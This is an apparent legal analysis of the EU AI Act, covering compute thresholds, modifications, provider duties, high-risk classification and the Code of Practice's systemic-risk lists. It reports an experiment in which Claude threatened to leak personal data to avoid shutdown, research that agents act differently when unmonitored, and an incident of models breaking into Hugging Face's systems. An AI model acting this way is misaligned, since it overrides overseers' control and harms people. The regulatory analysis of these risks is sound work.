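A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines set an indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification, at one third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or training on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses less than 0.01% of the original compute.

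A company that cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the ordinary rule allows 5 trillion tokens of further training, while the fallback allows only about 80 billion. A company can therefore face a much stricter limit if the original provider does not publish its compute figures.

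For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. These rules seem to have been hypothetical in 2025. In its report on the draft guidelines, the law firm Pinsent Masons said the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger them. The final guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

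The rule's weakness is that it measures compute, and a modification that uses little compute can have large effects. Someone with access to a model's weights can remove much of its safety training this way. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a modification as a significant change in systemic risk. However, its *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly, telling companies that they become providers "specifically" above one third. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications affect systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones, including attempts to strip out safeguards with little compute.

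### How well compute tracks risk

CERRE (2025) criticises the thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality. A single number favours some ways of building a model over others.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If only the parameters in use are counted, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 threshold. An EU official quoted by Pinsent Masons acknowledged that many models probably exceed the threshold, while DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

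A company can also use distillation to transfer abilities from another company's frontier model to a small one, without counting the compute used to train the frontier model. If the frontier model's own provider had made the same small model, the broad view of the lifecycle would probably keep it in the systemic-risk class. Two models with the same abilities could therefore be subject to different rules depending on who made them.

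The Act has remedies both for models wrongly included in the class and for models wrongly left out, but they are unequal. A provider has a strong incentive to file a rebuttal if its model is wrongly included, but no incentive to report that its model is wrongly left out. The count also relies on what providers declare. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses ways to detect undeclared training runs, such as protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

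An alternative is to measure capability directly. Another study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores on existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge into one measure. It weights the benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method, and the regulator picks a reference model to set the threshold. This would identify efficient models that are capable but fall below a compute threshold. But a provider cannot run benchmarks on a model it has not yet trained, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between the leading models once they all score near the top. Compute is known earlier and is harder to manipulate, so it works better for deciding which models to scrutinise than for making the final decision about whether a model poses systemic risk.

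A third Joint Research Centre study proposes also measuring systemic risk by how widely people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This fits the legal definition of systemic risk, which mentions reach, but it would cover more providers and require regulators to monitor effects such as bias and misinformation.

### Attempts to change the thresholds

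The systemic-risk threshold was still 10^25 in the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026, unchanged by the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were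 likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

Raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the Spanish presidency's 2023 draft, would remove the presumption of systemic risk for the 405-billion-parameter model. The AI Office could then concentrate on fewer providers, but it would rely more on designation, which is slower, to cover smaller models with dangerous abilities. A higher threshold is easier to defend if the Commission also adopts a capability measure.

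The 10^23 line for general-purpose models is only in the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it at any time.

### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

Some dangerous models would remain outside the regime even if they were trained with more compute. ESM3, a protein-design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, can be downloaded, while the 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions are accessed through an API with safety filters.

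In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They would like the model's providers to have systemic-risk duties, but conclude that the current rules do not impose them.

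The obstacle is the first test, because ESM3 generates proteins and the guidelines' criterion is whether a model can generate language, images or video. Their list of excluded models includes one for "physical systems", next to weather models. Unless ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model, the Commission cannot designate it under Annex XIII, although the annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues see this mention as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because general language models can also process biological sequences, and lawmakers may have had those models in mind.

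The paper also wrongly gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which would put it well above the 10^23 threshold. EvolutionaryScale reported that figure for its largest model. Based on 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens the paper reports, the smallest version used about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. This downloadable version therefore fails both parts of the indicative test, while the 98-billion-parameter version fails only the part about what a model generates.

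Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to include many tasks within biology and then designate ESM3, or it could revise the guidelines to adopt that reading. Lawmakers could let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose, or the EU could add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods. A broad reading would be the quickest remedy, since the guidelines already allow exceptions for versatile models that fail the indicative test. But it would stretch the meaning of "general", and a court might not accept it. Amending the Act would take longer but would address the underlying problem that a specialised model can be dangerous without being general.

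Researchers disagree about how dangerous ESM3 is. The paper's ratings are subjective judgements based on documentation rather than experiments, and it cites other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world risk. Designation would do little about copies of the small version that people have already downloaded.

### Models used only inside the company

The duties apply to providers that place a model on the market, which can include companies that keep a model for their own use. Recital 97 exempts such a model only when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and when the use does not affect people's rights. The European Commission accordingly lists internal use that is essential to a product, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, among its examples of placing on the market.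 A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to decide on loans in the EU would be covered, even if no customer sees the model.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that AI developers use only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act, and considers the question especially important for AI systems that help to build their successors.

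Whether the Act covers such a model depends on what the company does with it. If the model writes much of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in the EU, the company could hardly deny that the model is essential to the product. If researchers only run experiments with it, the company can rely on the exclusion for research and development in Article 3(63). But that exclusion applies to models "before they are placed on the market", and it is unclear whether that includes a model the company never means to release.

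The lifecycle concept may settle some of these cases. If an internal model comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, it would be part of that model under the Commission's broad definition, and the provider would have to assess its risks too. The argument for falling outside the Act is strongest for an internal model that comes from a separate run and is used only for research, even if it is the company's most capable model.

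## What providers must document, and what happens when a model is built into a system

Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the four duties in Article 53, even if the model is small and harmless. These duties mostly require the provider to describe its model, and they set no level of safety or accuracy that the model must reach.

### What every provider must write down

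| Duty | Audience | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Information for building the model into a system (Annex XII) | Downstream providers | Exempt, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | The provider itself | Not exempt |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Not exempt |

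Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical documentation to cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Providers of systemic-risk models must also describe their evaluation strategies and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

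Downstream providers receive the information listed in Annex XII, which is less than Annex XI requires. Annex XII covers what a company needs to connect the model to its product, such as the format and maximum size of inputs, the software versions and the licence. It also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. Unlike Annex XI, it does not cover evaluation results or how the provider looked for biases in the data.

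A CV-ranking vendor would want both, and its best argument for getting them is that Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to supply information that gives downstream companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and helps them meet their own legal duties. Under Article 53(6), the Commission can extend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act as the technology develops.

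The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. The public summary of training content must follow a template from the AI Office.

Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), a law-firm guide, sets out the conditions for the open-source exemption. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training data, which makes sense because people can't determine that data from the weights.

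A developer that never licenses its model to others still has these duties if it builds the model into its own AI system and releases that system. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models, which makes it much less useful to a company that uses its most capable model only internally.

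### The extra duties for systemic-risk models

*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
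- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers may use the Code to show that they meet these duties until a European harmonised standard exists. Following such a standard would give them a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

### Purpose as information

Annexes XI and XII still require providers to document "the tasks that the model is intended to perform", the kinds of AI systems it can be built into, and its acceptable-use policy. Annex IV, the equivalent list for high-risk AI systems, likewise begins with the system's intended purpose.

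Stating an intended use has different legal effects for systems and models. A vendor that describes its product as a tool for ranking job applicants makes it high-risk. But if the provider of a 405-billion-parameter model, trained with compute well above the systemic-risk threshold, declares that the model is only for customer service and bans every other use, the Act still presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider still has to test it for dangerous capabilities. Under the Council's 2022 text, excluding all high-risk uses would have removed the provider's duties.

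The statement of purpose is still useful to downstream companies. A CV-ranking vendor, for example, can use it to check what the provider designed the model for and whether the provider's terms allow its use in recruitment.

### A CV-ranking tool built on a general-purpose model

A vendor might license a model through an API, add instructions for scoring applications against a job profile, and sell the result to retailers under its own name. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it chose recruitment as the purpose and released the product. The model's provider does not become the provider of that system, even though its model produces every score. It keeps its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55. A retailer that builds the same tool for its own HR department is also the provider of a high-risk system, since the Act covers systems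 that companies put into service for their own use.

For its conformity assessment, the vendor needs more information and access than Annex XII guarantees. It must know which version of the model it is using and how long that version will stay available, because the assessment covers the system the vendor tested. It should know about failure modes, such as a tendency to favour whichever CV comes first. It also needs enough access to the model, at fixed settings, to compare its outputs for thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

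Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

Until July 2026, the list covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but did not mention models. A model provider could have argued that it fell outside the list, although a model is arguably a component. The European Parliament and Council removed the doubt in the Digital Omnibus by adding "AI model". They also introduced fines for breaching this duty of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, usually whichever is higher.

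The amended Article 25(4) still leaves much to bargaining power because it does not list what the agreement must contain. A small vendor will probably have to accept the model provider's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which would help, but the sentence that allows this still mentions only tools, services, components and processes. Lawmakers may have overlooked this sentence when they added models to the paragraph's first sentence.

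Article 25(4) waives the written agreement for suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open model therefore needs a written agreement with every vendor that builds a high-risk system on the model, even though it generally does not have to write Annex XII documentation for downstream companies. The developer may not know that these vendors exist, because anyone can download the weights. The licence might serve as the agreement if it contained enough information, but the Act does not settle this.

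CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), written before the amendment, argues more broadly that real value chains are often more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles suggest. For example, the CV-ranking vendor might access the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer.

Article 25 applies to recruitment and the other Annex III uses only from 2 December 2027. Until then, vendors preparing for that date have to rely on the Article 53 documentation and whatever they can negotiate.

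### When a user repurposes a chat assistant

Instead of buying a recruitment tool, the retailer's HR manager could paste 200 applications into a chat assistant and ask for the best ten. The assistant is usually a general-purpose AI system, which Article 3(66) defines as a system that runs on a general-purpose model and can serve various purposes, both directly and as part of other systems.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. The deployer would then need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system it did not build.

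Under Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the retailer. Since the 2026 amendment, this duty has expressly included providing, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the retailer probably won't see the training data.

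The original provider can avoid this duty to help customers by clearly specifying that they must not turn its system into a high-risk one. For a provider with millions of customers, adding a sentence to its terms costs far less than supporting each customer's conformity assessment. The customers who most need help may therefore have no right to it.

The retailer could also take on these duties without its management knowing. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article in CEE Legal Matters by the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi, describes an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot even though Microsoft's terms forbid it. A rejected applicant requests their personal data and learns that an AI system contributed to the decision. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rule a "massive time bomb" for companies in this position.

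The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "under its authority", so if the retailer had banned the practice and enforced the ban, it could argue in its defence that the employee acted outside its authority. The argument would be much weaker if managers had relied on the rankings for months, even if a written policy forbade it.

### The draft guidelines on broadly marketed systems

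So far, the example assumes that the chat assistant was not high-risk when its provider released it. The European Commission questioned that assumption in the draft classification guidelines it published on 19 May 2026.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission draft covers systems with many purposes, including general-purpose AI systems. If the provider's materials promote such a system for almost any task without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. These materials include contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all of them.

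A provider that wanted to exclude recruitment from its assistant's uses could not rely on a clause in its terms alone. It would also have to remove "shortlist your candidates" from its sample prompts and stop its sales staff from presenting the assistant to HR departments as a screening tool. It could still advertise the assistant for filing CV data, a task the Commission treats as exempt.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the draft treats several AI systems as one when each system's output influences a decision, so combining tools would not avoid the high-risk classification. For example, a tool that only extracts data from CVs could become part of a high-risk system once its output goes to an assistant that ranks applicants.

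Paragraph 12 also affects who is responsible. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the Commission's reading makes the assistant high-risk from the start, the retailer that uses it to rank applicants is an ordinary deployer, and the assistant's provider must carry out the conformity assessment. Otherwise, the retailer bears most of the burden.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper assumes that the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose system. The law firm concludes that the draft largely confirms this, but that its presumption against broadly marketed systems "may set a high bar". The assumption fits poorly with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose by what the provider intends and says. Under Article 25, however, the user's choice of purpose can turn the user into a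 provider.

Another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists five principles in the draft that in some cases significantly broaden the high-risk rules. The first is the treatment of general-purpose AI.

Industry lawyers had prepared an objection before the draft appeared. In Bertuzzi's article, Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, says providers could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely not preventing that use. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a general chat assistant does not intend every task its customers use it for. Savova accepts that the argument fails if the provider's documentation refers directly to high-risk uses.

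The article's reply is that a provider whose acceptable-use policy permits a high-risk use knowingly accepts that use as a function of the product. Article 75(2) may lend this weak support. It requires authorities to cooperate when they suspect that a general-purpose AI system with at least one possible high-risk use breaks the rules, but it does not classify every system with such a use as high-risk.

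The Digital Omnibus gives the industry a better argument. Its new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent applies when creating such images is the system's intended purpose, or when it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers would not have needed the second case if every foreseeable use were also an intended one. Article 6 has no equivalent of that second case for high-risk uses. The draft also separates intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which makes it awkward to use foreseeability to decide what the provider intended.

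The Commission has a strong case when a provider advertises its assistant for recruitment but hides an exclusion in the terms, because Article 3(12) counts promotional materials and statements in determining a system's intended purpose. Its case is weaker against a provider that calls its assistant useful for everyday work and never mentions hiring. That provider has not specified recruitment as a use, and non-binding guidelines cannot add a presumption that the Act does not contain. The presumption still has a practical justification, since the provider can correct its marketing more easily than thousands of customers can assess its product.

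The presumption could also backfire, because providers that want to avoid high-risk status will probably exclude high-risk uses more clearly, and that exclusion may release them from the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2). A retailer that ignored the exclusion would become the provider and could not claim help under that paragraph. It might still invoke Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of AI systems and has no such opt-out, but a supplier that had forbidden the use would surely contest this.

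Some providers may see a business opportunity instead. Lawyers quoted by Bertuzzi expect permitted uses to become a selling point, with customers comparing acceptable-use policies as well as performance. Bertuzzi asks whether allowing a few important clients to screen CVs would make the whole of ChatGPT high-risk. The safest approach would be to offer a separately documented version for recruitment, complete its conformity assessment and exclude that use from the ordinary version, because each version could then have its own intended purpose.

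The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but had not published them by early December. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify when a change of use makes a customer the provider.

Even if paragraph 12 survives, the high-risk duties will not apply to most assistants released before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model, which providers of chat assistants often do, could well count as such a change.

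### Who supervises the system

When one company makes both the model and the system, a national authority and the AI Office could both examine the same product. Article 75 of the original Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gave the AI Office powers to supervise such systems but did not make it the only supervisor.

Since July 2026, under Article 75(1) as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office has been "exclusively competent" for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The amendment also covers cases where different companies in the same corporate group develop the model and the system. Otherwise, a group could have chosen its regulator by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the product. Recital 31 of the amendment cites the need for coherence and the reach of these systems as reasons for the change.

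The AI Office has exclusive power over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, except in areas with specialised supervisors. The exceptions are AI in products covered by the Annex I laws, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The exclusive power does cover recruitment systems. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the underlying model.

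For the CV-ranking example, the rules lead to these results:

| Arrangement | Provider of the high-risk system | Supervisor of that provider |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor builds a ranking tool on another company's model | The vendor | National authority |
| A model developer sells its own ranking tool | The model developer | AI Office |
| A retailer ranks applicants with an assistant whose provider clearly excludes this | The retailer | Probably the national authority |
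| A retailer ranks applicants with an assistant that its provider advertises for recruitment | The assistant's provider | AI Office, if the provider's group also developed the model |

The third result is uncertain because the rule in Article 75 depends on who *developed* the model and the system, and the retailer developed neither. But the retailer counts as the new provider under Article 25, and under recital 31 deployers that are outside the developer's group remain under national supervision. The fourth arrangement still involves two regulators, because a national authority supervises the retailer as a deployer.

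The AI Office's exclusive competence limits what a national authority can do about a large developer's own products. If the Irish authority suspects that a model developer's ranking tool discriminates against applicants in Ireland, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request with the relevant facts. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either say that it will use its enforcement powers or explain why it won't. Providers of these high-risk systems report serious incidents to the AI Office, which forwards the reports to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located.

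A national authority in charge of investigating the independent vendor's tool may need information about the model that the vendor never received, such as evaluation results. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to obtain this information and still cannot finish its investigation, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

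## How the Code of Practice defines the systemic risks to assess

Providers of systemic-risk models can't work out what to test from a stated purpose, as the vendor of a CV-ranking tool can. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act defines the term in a single sentence and gives no binding list. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, names four risks that every signatory must assess and sets out a procedure for finding others.

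### The conditions in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(2), a risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a risk to be systemic:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can result from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
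- It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it.

The most disputed word is "specific". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three readings. The narrowest requires the whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The broadest requires only that the risk come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Generating text would count as such a capability, so large-scale discrimination and false statements could be systemic risks. The comparative reading falls between these and requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. For example, help with a chemical weapon would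 be a systemic risk if an older model gave only slight help and a frontier model gave far more.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading but think the comparative one prevails. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models. Oddly, under the comparative reading, a serious harm is not a systemic risk if much weaker models are as likely to cause it as frontier models, however common the harm is.

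The comparative reading also fits poorly with the Commission's power to designate models for their reach. The Commission accepted in a March 2025 Q&A that some models below the frontier may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). A popular model of middling capability could therefore be in the systemic-risk class even though none of its risks is significantly higher than in other models. Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk by the size and spread of the harm, and stating separately which models the duties cover. This would let lawmakers spare small companies the cost of compliance without implying that small models cannot cause large-scale harm.

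The condition about the EU market is also open to a narrow reading. Parliament and the Council based the Act on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the internal market, so "market" could be read in a purely economic sense. Large-scale discrimination might then not meet the condition, because it violates people's dignity but its economic effects may be diffuse. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "market" as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. Article 3(65) gives them some support, since it allows the market impact to result from harm to those rights. They also point out that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but no such condition. The condition would seldom exclude a large harm to health or safety, because such harms almost always cost money.

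A widely used model meets the value-chain condition most easily, because a flaw such as a tendency to invent facts can appear at once in the legal, medical and educational products built on it.

The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy* summarises a paper in which Theodoros Karathanasis criticises the definition for using both "high-impact" and "significant impact". Because the terms overlap, readers can confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects, and Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. The Code does little to prevent this. Under its recital (i), signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of Articles 3(2) and 3(65), but those articles include the definition he criticises.

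### The two routes in Measure 2.1

Under Measure 2.1, signatories identify systemic risks in two ways. Every signatory identifies the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, regardless of its model's characteristics. It also compiles a list of candidate risks, analyses them and decides which are systemic. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the four specified risks a "mandatory floor".

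The rest of the assessment covers only the risks that the signatory has identified. If the signatory drops a risk at this step, it does not develop a scenario for that risk, evaluate the model for it or decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional-law blog, points out that the Act's rules for AI systems rely on lists of banned practices and sensitive areas, while systemic risk depends on a model's effects. The Code's fixed route also uses a list, but it lists harms instead of uses.

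### The four specified risks

The first risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. A model could lower the barriers by guiding a novice through producing a toxin, or increase the damage by helping an expert make a pathogen more contagious. Because the change must be significant, repeating textbook information would probably not count.

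The same two-part test applies to cyber offence, which covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The Code gives the examples of finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code that exploits them, using the model in live operations and scaling up attacks. A model that finds an unknown flaw in hospital software and attacks every hospital that uses it clearly fits this description, while one that drafts a single fraudulent email does not.

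Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It can happen without a malicious user, and its definition contains nothing like "significantly lowering the barriers". According to the Code, possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and autonomously creating or improving AI models.

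Harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, when it targets whole populations or people who make important decisions. The Code emphasizes long conversations and influence that people do not notice. A campaign that sends each voter a false message tailored to their fears would qualify, as would an attempt to deceive a central banker before an interest-rate decision. A chatbot that gives many people bad advice without any strategy behind it fits less clearly. According to the description, capabilities for such manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. The descriptions of the other three risks do not mention fundamental rights.

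A signatory cannot avoid assessing these four risks by arguing that its model fails the conditions in Article 3(65), but it can still conclude that a risk is low. If a model has little knowledge of chemistry, for example, the analysis can be short, because recital (c) of the Code makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

### The open route and its lists

The open route begins with five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory must also draw on a list of examples when it compiles its candidates. These are risks of major accidents, and risks to:

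- critical sectors or infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes;
- public mental health;
- freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination and privacy;
- the environment and non-human welfare.

The examples also include risks from concentration of power and from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

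To compile this list, the signatory considers general research and incident databases, what it knows about its own and similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has published or sent to it. It then examines the nature of each candidate risk under Appendix 1.2 and the risk's sources under Appendix 1.3.

Appendix 1.2.1 repeats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics". Appendix 1.2.2 adds six contributing ones:

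- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may appear only at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- The damage is very hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code has no rule for scoring the six contributing characteristics. A risk is systemic if and only if it has all three essential characteristics, so the contributing ones mostly help with borderline cases. The first contributing characteristic is that the risk increases with capabilities. This would be redundant under the comparative reading of "specific", because a risk that had to be significantly higher in the most advanced models would always increase with capabilities. The redundancy is only a modest argument for a broader reading, since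 checklists often overlap.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, and signatories may consider others:

| Group | Sources |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (Appendix 1.3.1) | Cyber offence; acquiring CBRN or similar weapons; seriously and persistently infringing fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomy; learning new tasks; long-term planning; self-reasoning; evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling several types of data; using tools and computers; controlling physical systems |
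| Propensities (Appendix 1.3.2) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; hallucination; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; power-seeking and harmful resistance to new goals; colluding with other AI; conflict or poor coordination with other AI |
| Affordances and context (Appendix 1.3.3) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; exposure to theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerable surroundings; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI; inappropriate use |

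None of these is a risk in itself. Automating AI research is a capability that developers pursue because it would speed up their own work. The signatory has to work out what harm could follow, such as a model helping to build a successor whose behaviour nobody understands. The neighbouring entry on self-improvement and the definition of loss of control relate to the same danger.

The Code lists misalignment as a propensity because it concerns what a model tends to do. Two models may be equally able to deceive a user, but only one may do so unprompted. The Code separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values. A model that deletes a user's files after misreading an instruction goes against the user's intent, while one that faithfully follows a racist instruction goes against human values.

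Evading human oversight deserves special attention because it can undermine the evidence about every other source of systemic risk. The entry on self-reasoning includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that AI agents, systems that pursue goals through a series of actions, can appear to follow instructions when they expect to be monitored but behave differently when they don't. Good test results from such a model would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

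Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that shows how the three groups combine. Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the internal emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Nobody lost control of anything outside the simulation. The threat required the capability to plan, a propensity to resist shutdown, and access to email, and removing any of the three would have prevented it.

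With these lists, a signatory starts its assessment from what its model can do, how it tends to behave and what its setting allows, whereas the vendor of a CV-ranking tool starts from the intended purpose it chose. According to the European Commission, the rules apply to a general-purpose model "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use".

The ways people might use a model are still evidence of its systemic risks. Recital (b) of the Code includes other software into which people may foreseeably integrate the model, and the last entry in Appendix 1.3.3 covers applications that do not suit the model's capabilities or propensities. If someone could foreseeably connect the model to a laboratory robot, the provider must therefore consider what would happen, even if it advertises the model for a different use.

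### An example: companion chatbots and mental health

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, partner or confidant, often over many months. Users might become dependent on them or withdraw from other people, and the chatbots might encourage delusions or self-harm. A signatory might offer its model both in its own popular chat assistant and, through an API, to companies that make companion apps.

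The Code names public mental health among its examples, so the signatory can hardly leave risks to it off the list of candidates. Deciding whether such a risk has the three essential characteristics is harder.

| Condition | Case for including the risk | Case for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Better memory, speech and persuasion make users more dependent than weaker models do | Apps that run on old, weak models cause similar dependence |
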